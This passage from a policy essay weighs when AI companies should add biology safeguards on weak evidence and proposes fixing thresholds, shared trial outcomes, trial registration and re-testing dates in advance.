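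Safeguards can also be temporary. If better evidence shows that they were unnecessary, the company can remove them, and the false alarm will have caused only a few months of restrictions. The company cannot undo a pandemic or the release of an AI model for anybody to download.

One argument against acting on weak evidence is that safeguards also block useful research, because dangerous and useful biology overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026. The aim was to reduce false positives, so most of the original blocks had evidently stopped work that Anthropic didn't want to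 prevent. Virology and toxicology remained blocked, though people in those fields often do research that protects against disease.

Critics can also object that a "not shown to be safe" rule would restrict nearly every AI model tested in small trials, including harmless ones, because a trial with ten people per group will almost never rule out a doubling. The threshold would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest. And if a strict company loses its users to a careless one, its safeguards hurt its business without making anyone safer.

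These objections are stronger against broad or permanent restrictions than against narrow ones. Anthropic now releases the same AI model in two forms, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted version. Such a system lowers C_false, so a smaller probability of danger can justify it. It works less well for independent researchers and small laboratories, who may find it harder to get approval. I would accept weak evidence for safeguards that are narrow, reversible and open to exceptions, but demand much better evidence for a general ban on AI help with biology.

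### Rules to fix in advance

Much of this disagreement would remain even with perfect statistics, because people weigh the two errors differently. But a company can prevent some of it by committing to certain choices before it sees any results.

A company first chooses the cut-off and the cost ratio or probability that triggers action. Along with the benchmark, it should write down what will happen if a model passes and which findings could overrule that result. Mythos 5.1 passed four of Anthropic's five benchmarks for notable capability, and the verdict then depended on other evidence. The company can still depart from its plan, but outsiders will be able to see that it did.

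Trials also need shared outcomes. Every trial with beginners could include at least one common task, a comparison group with only the internet, and a published count of successes in each group. Giving some participants in each trial the same older AI model would help even more. A later trial could then compare the new model with the old one directly, even with different recruits, graders and laboratories, because those differences would affect both groups equally. This would require extra participants and keeping an old model available for years.

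Researchers should register which moderators they will test, preferably one or two, and how they will define the categories. They can explore others afterwards, but a moderator found that way should lead to a new trial, not an exemption. If a company wants to treat smaller AI models or trained users differently, it can randomise that feature within a trial.

Companies should register trials before recruiting participants and publish the results by a fixed date, even if the results are null or the trial was abandoned. SB 53 requires companies to summarize their risk assessments, but a public register would do more to reveal trials missing from those summaries.

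Finally, each decision needs a date for re-testing. Suppose that a company thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so it will act once the chance of a doubling reaches 20%. Based on the laboratory estimate, the chance is 13%, so the company adds no safeguards yet. If uplift grows by 25% a year, the chance reaches 20% after about five months. The trial ended in August 2025, so on these assumptions re-testing would have been due in January 2026, a month before Hong and colleagues published the full results.
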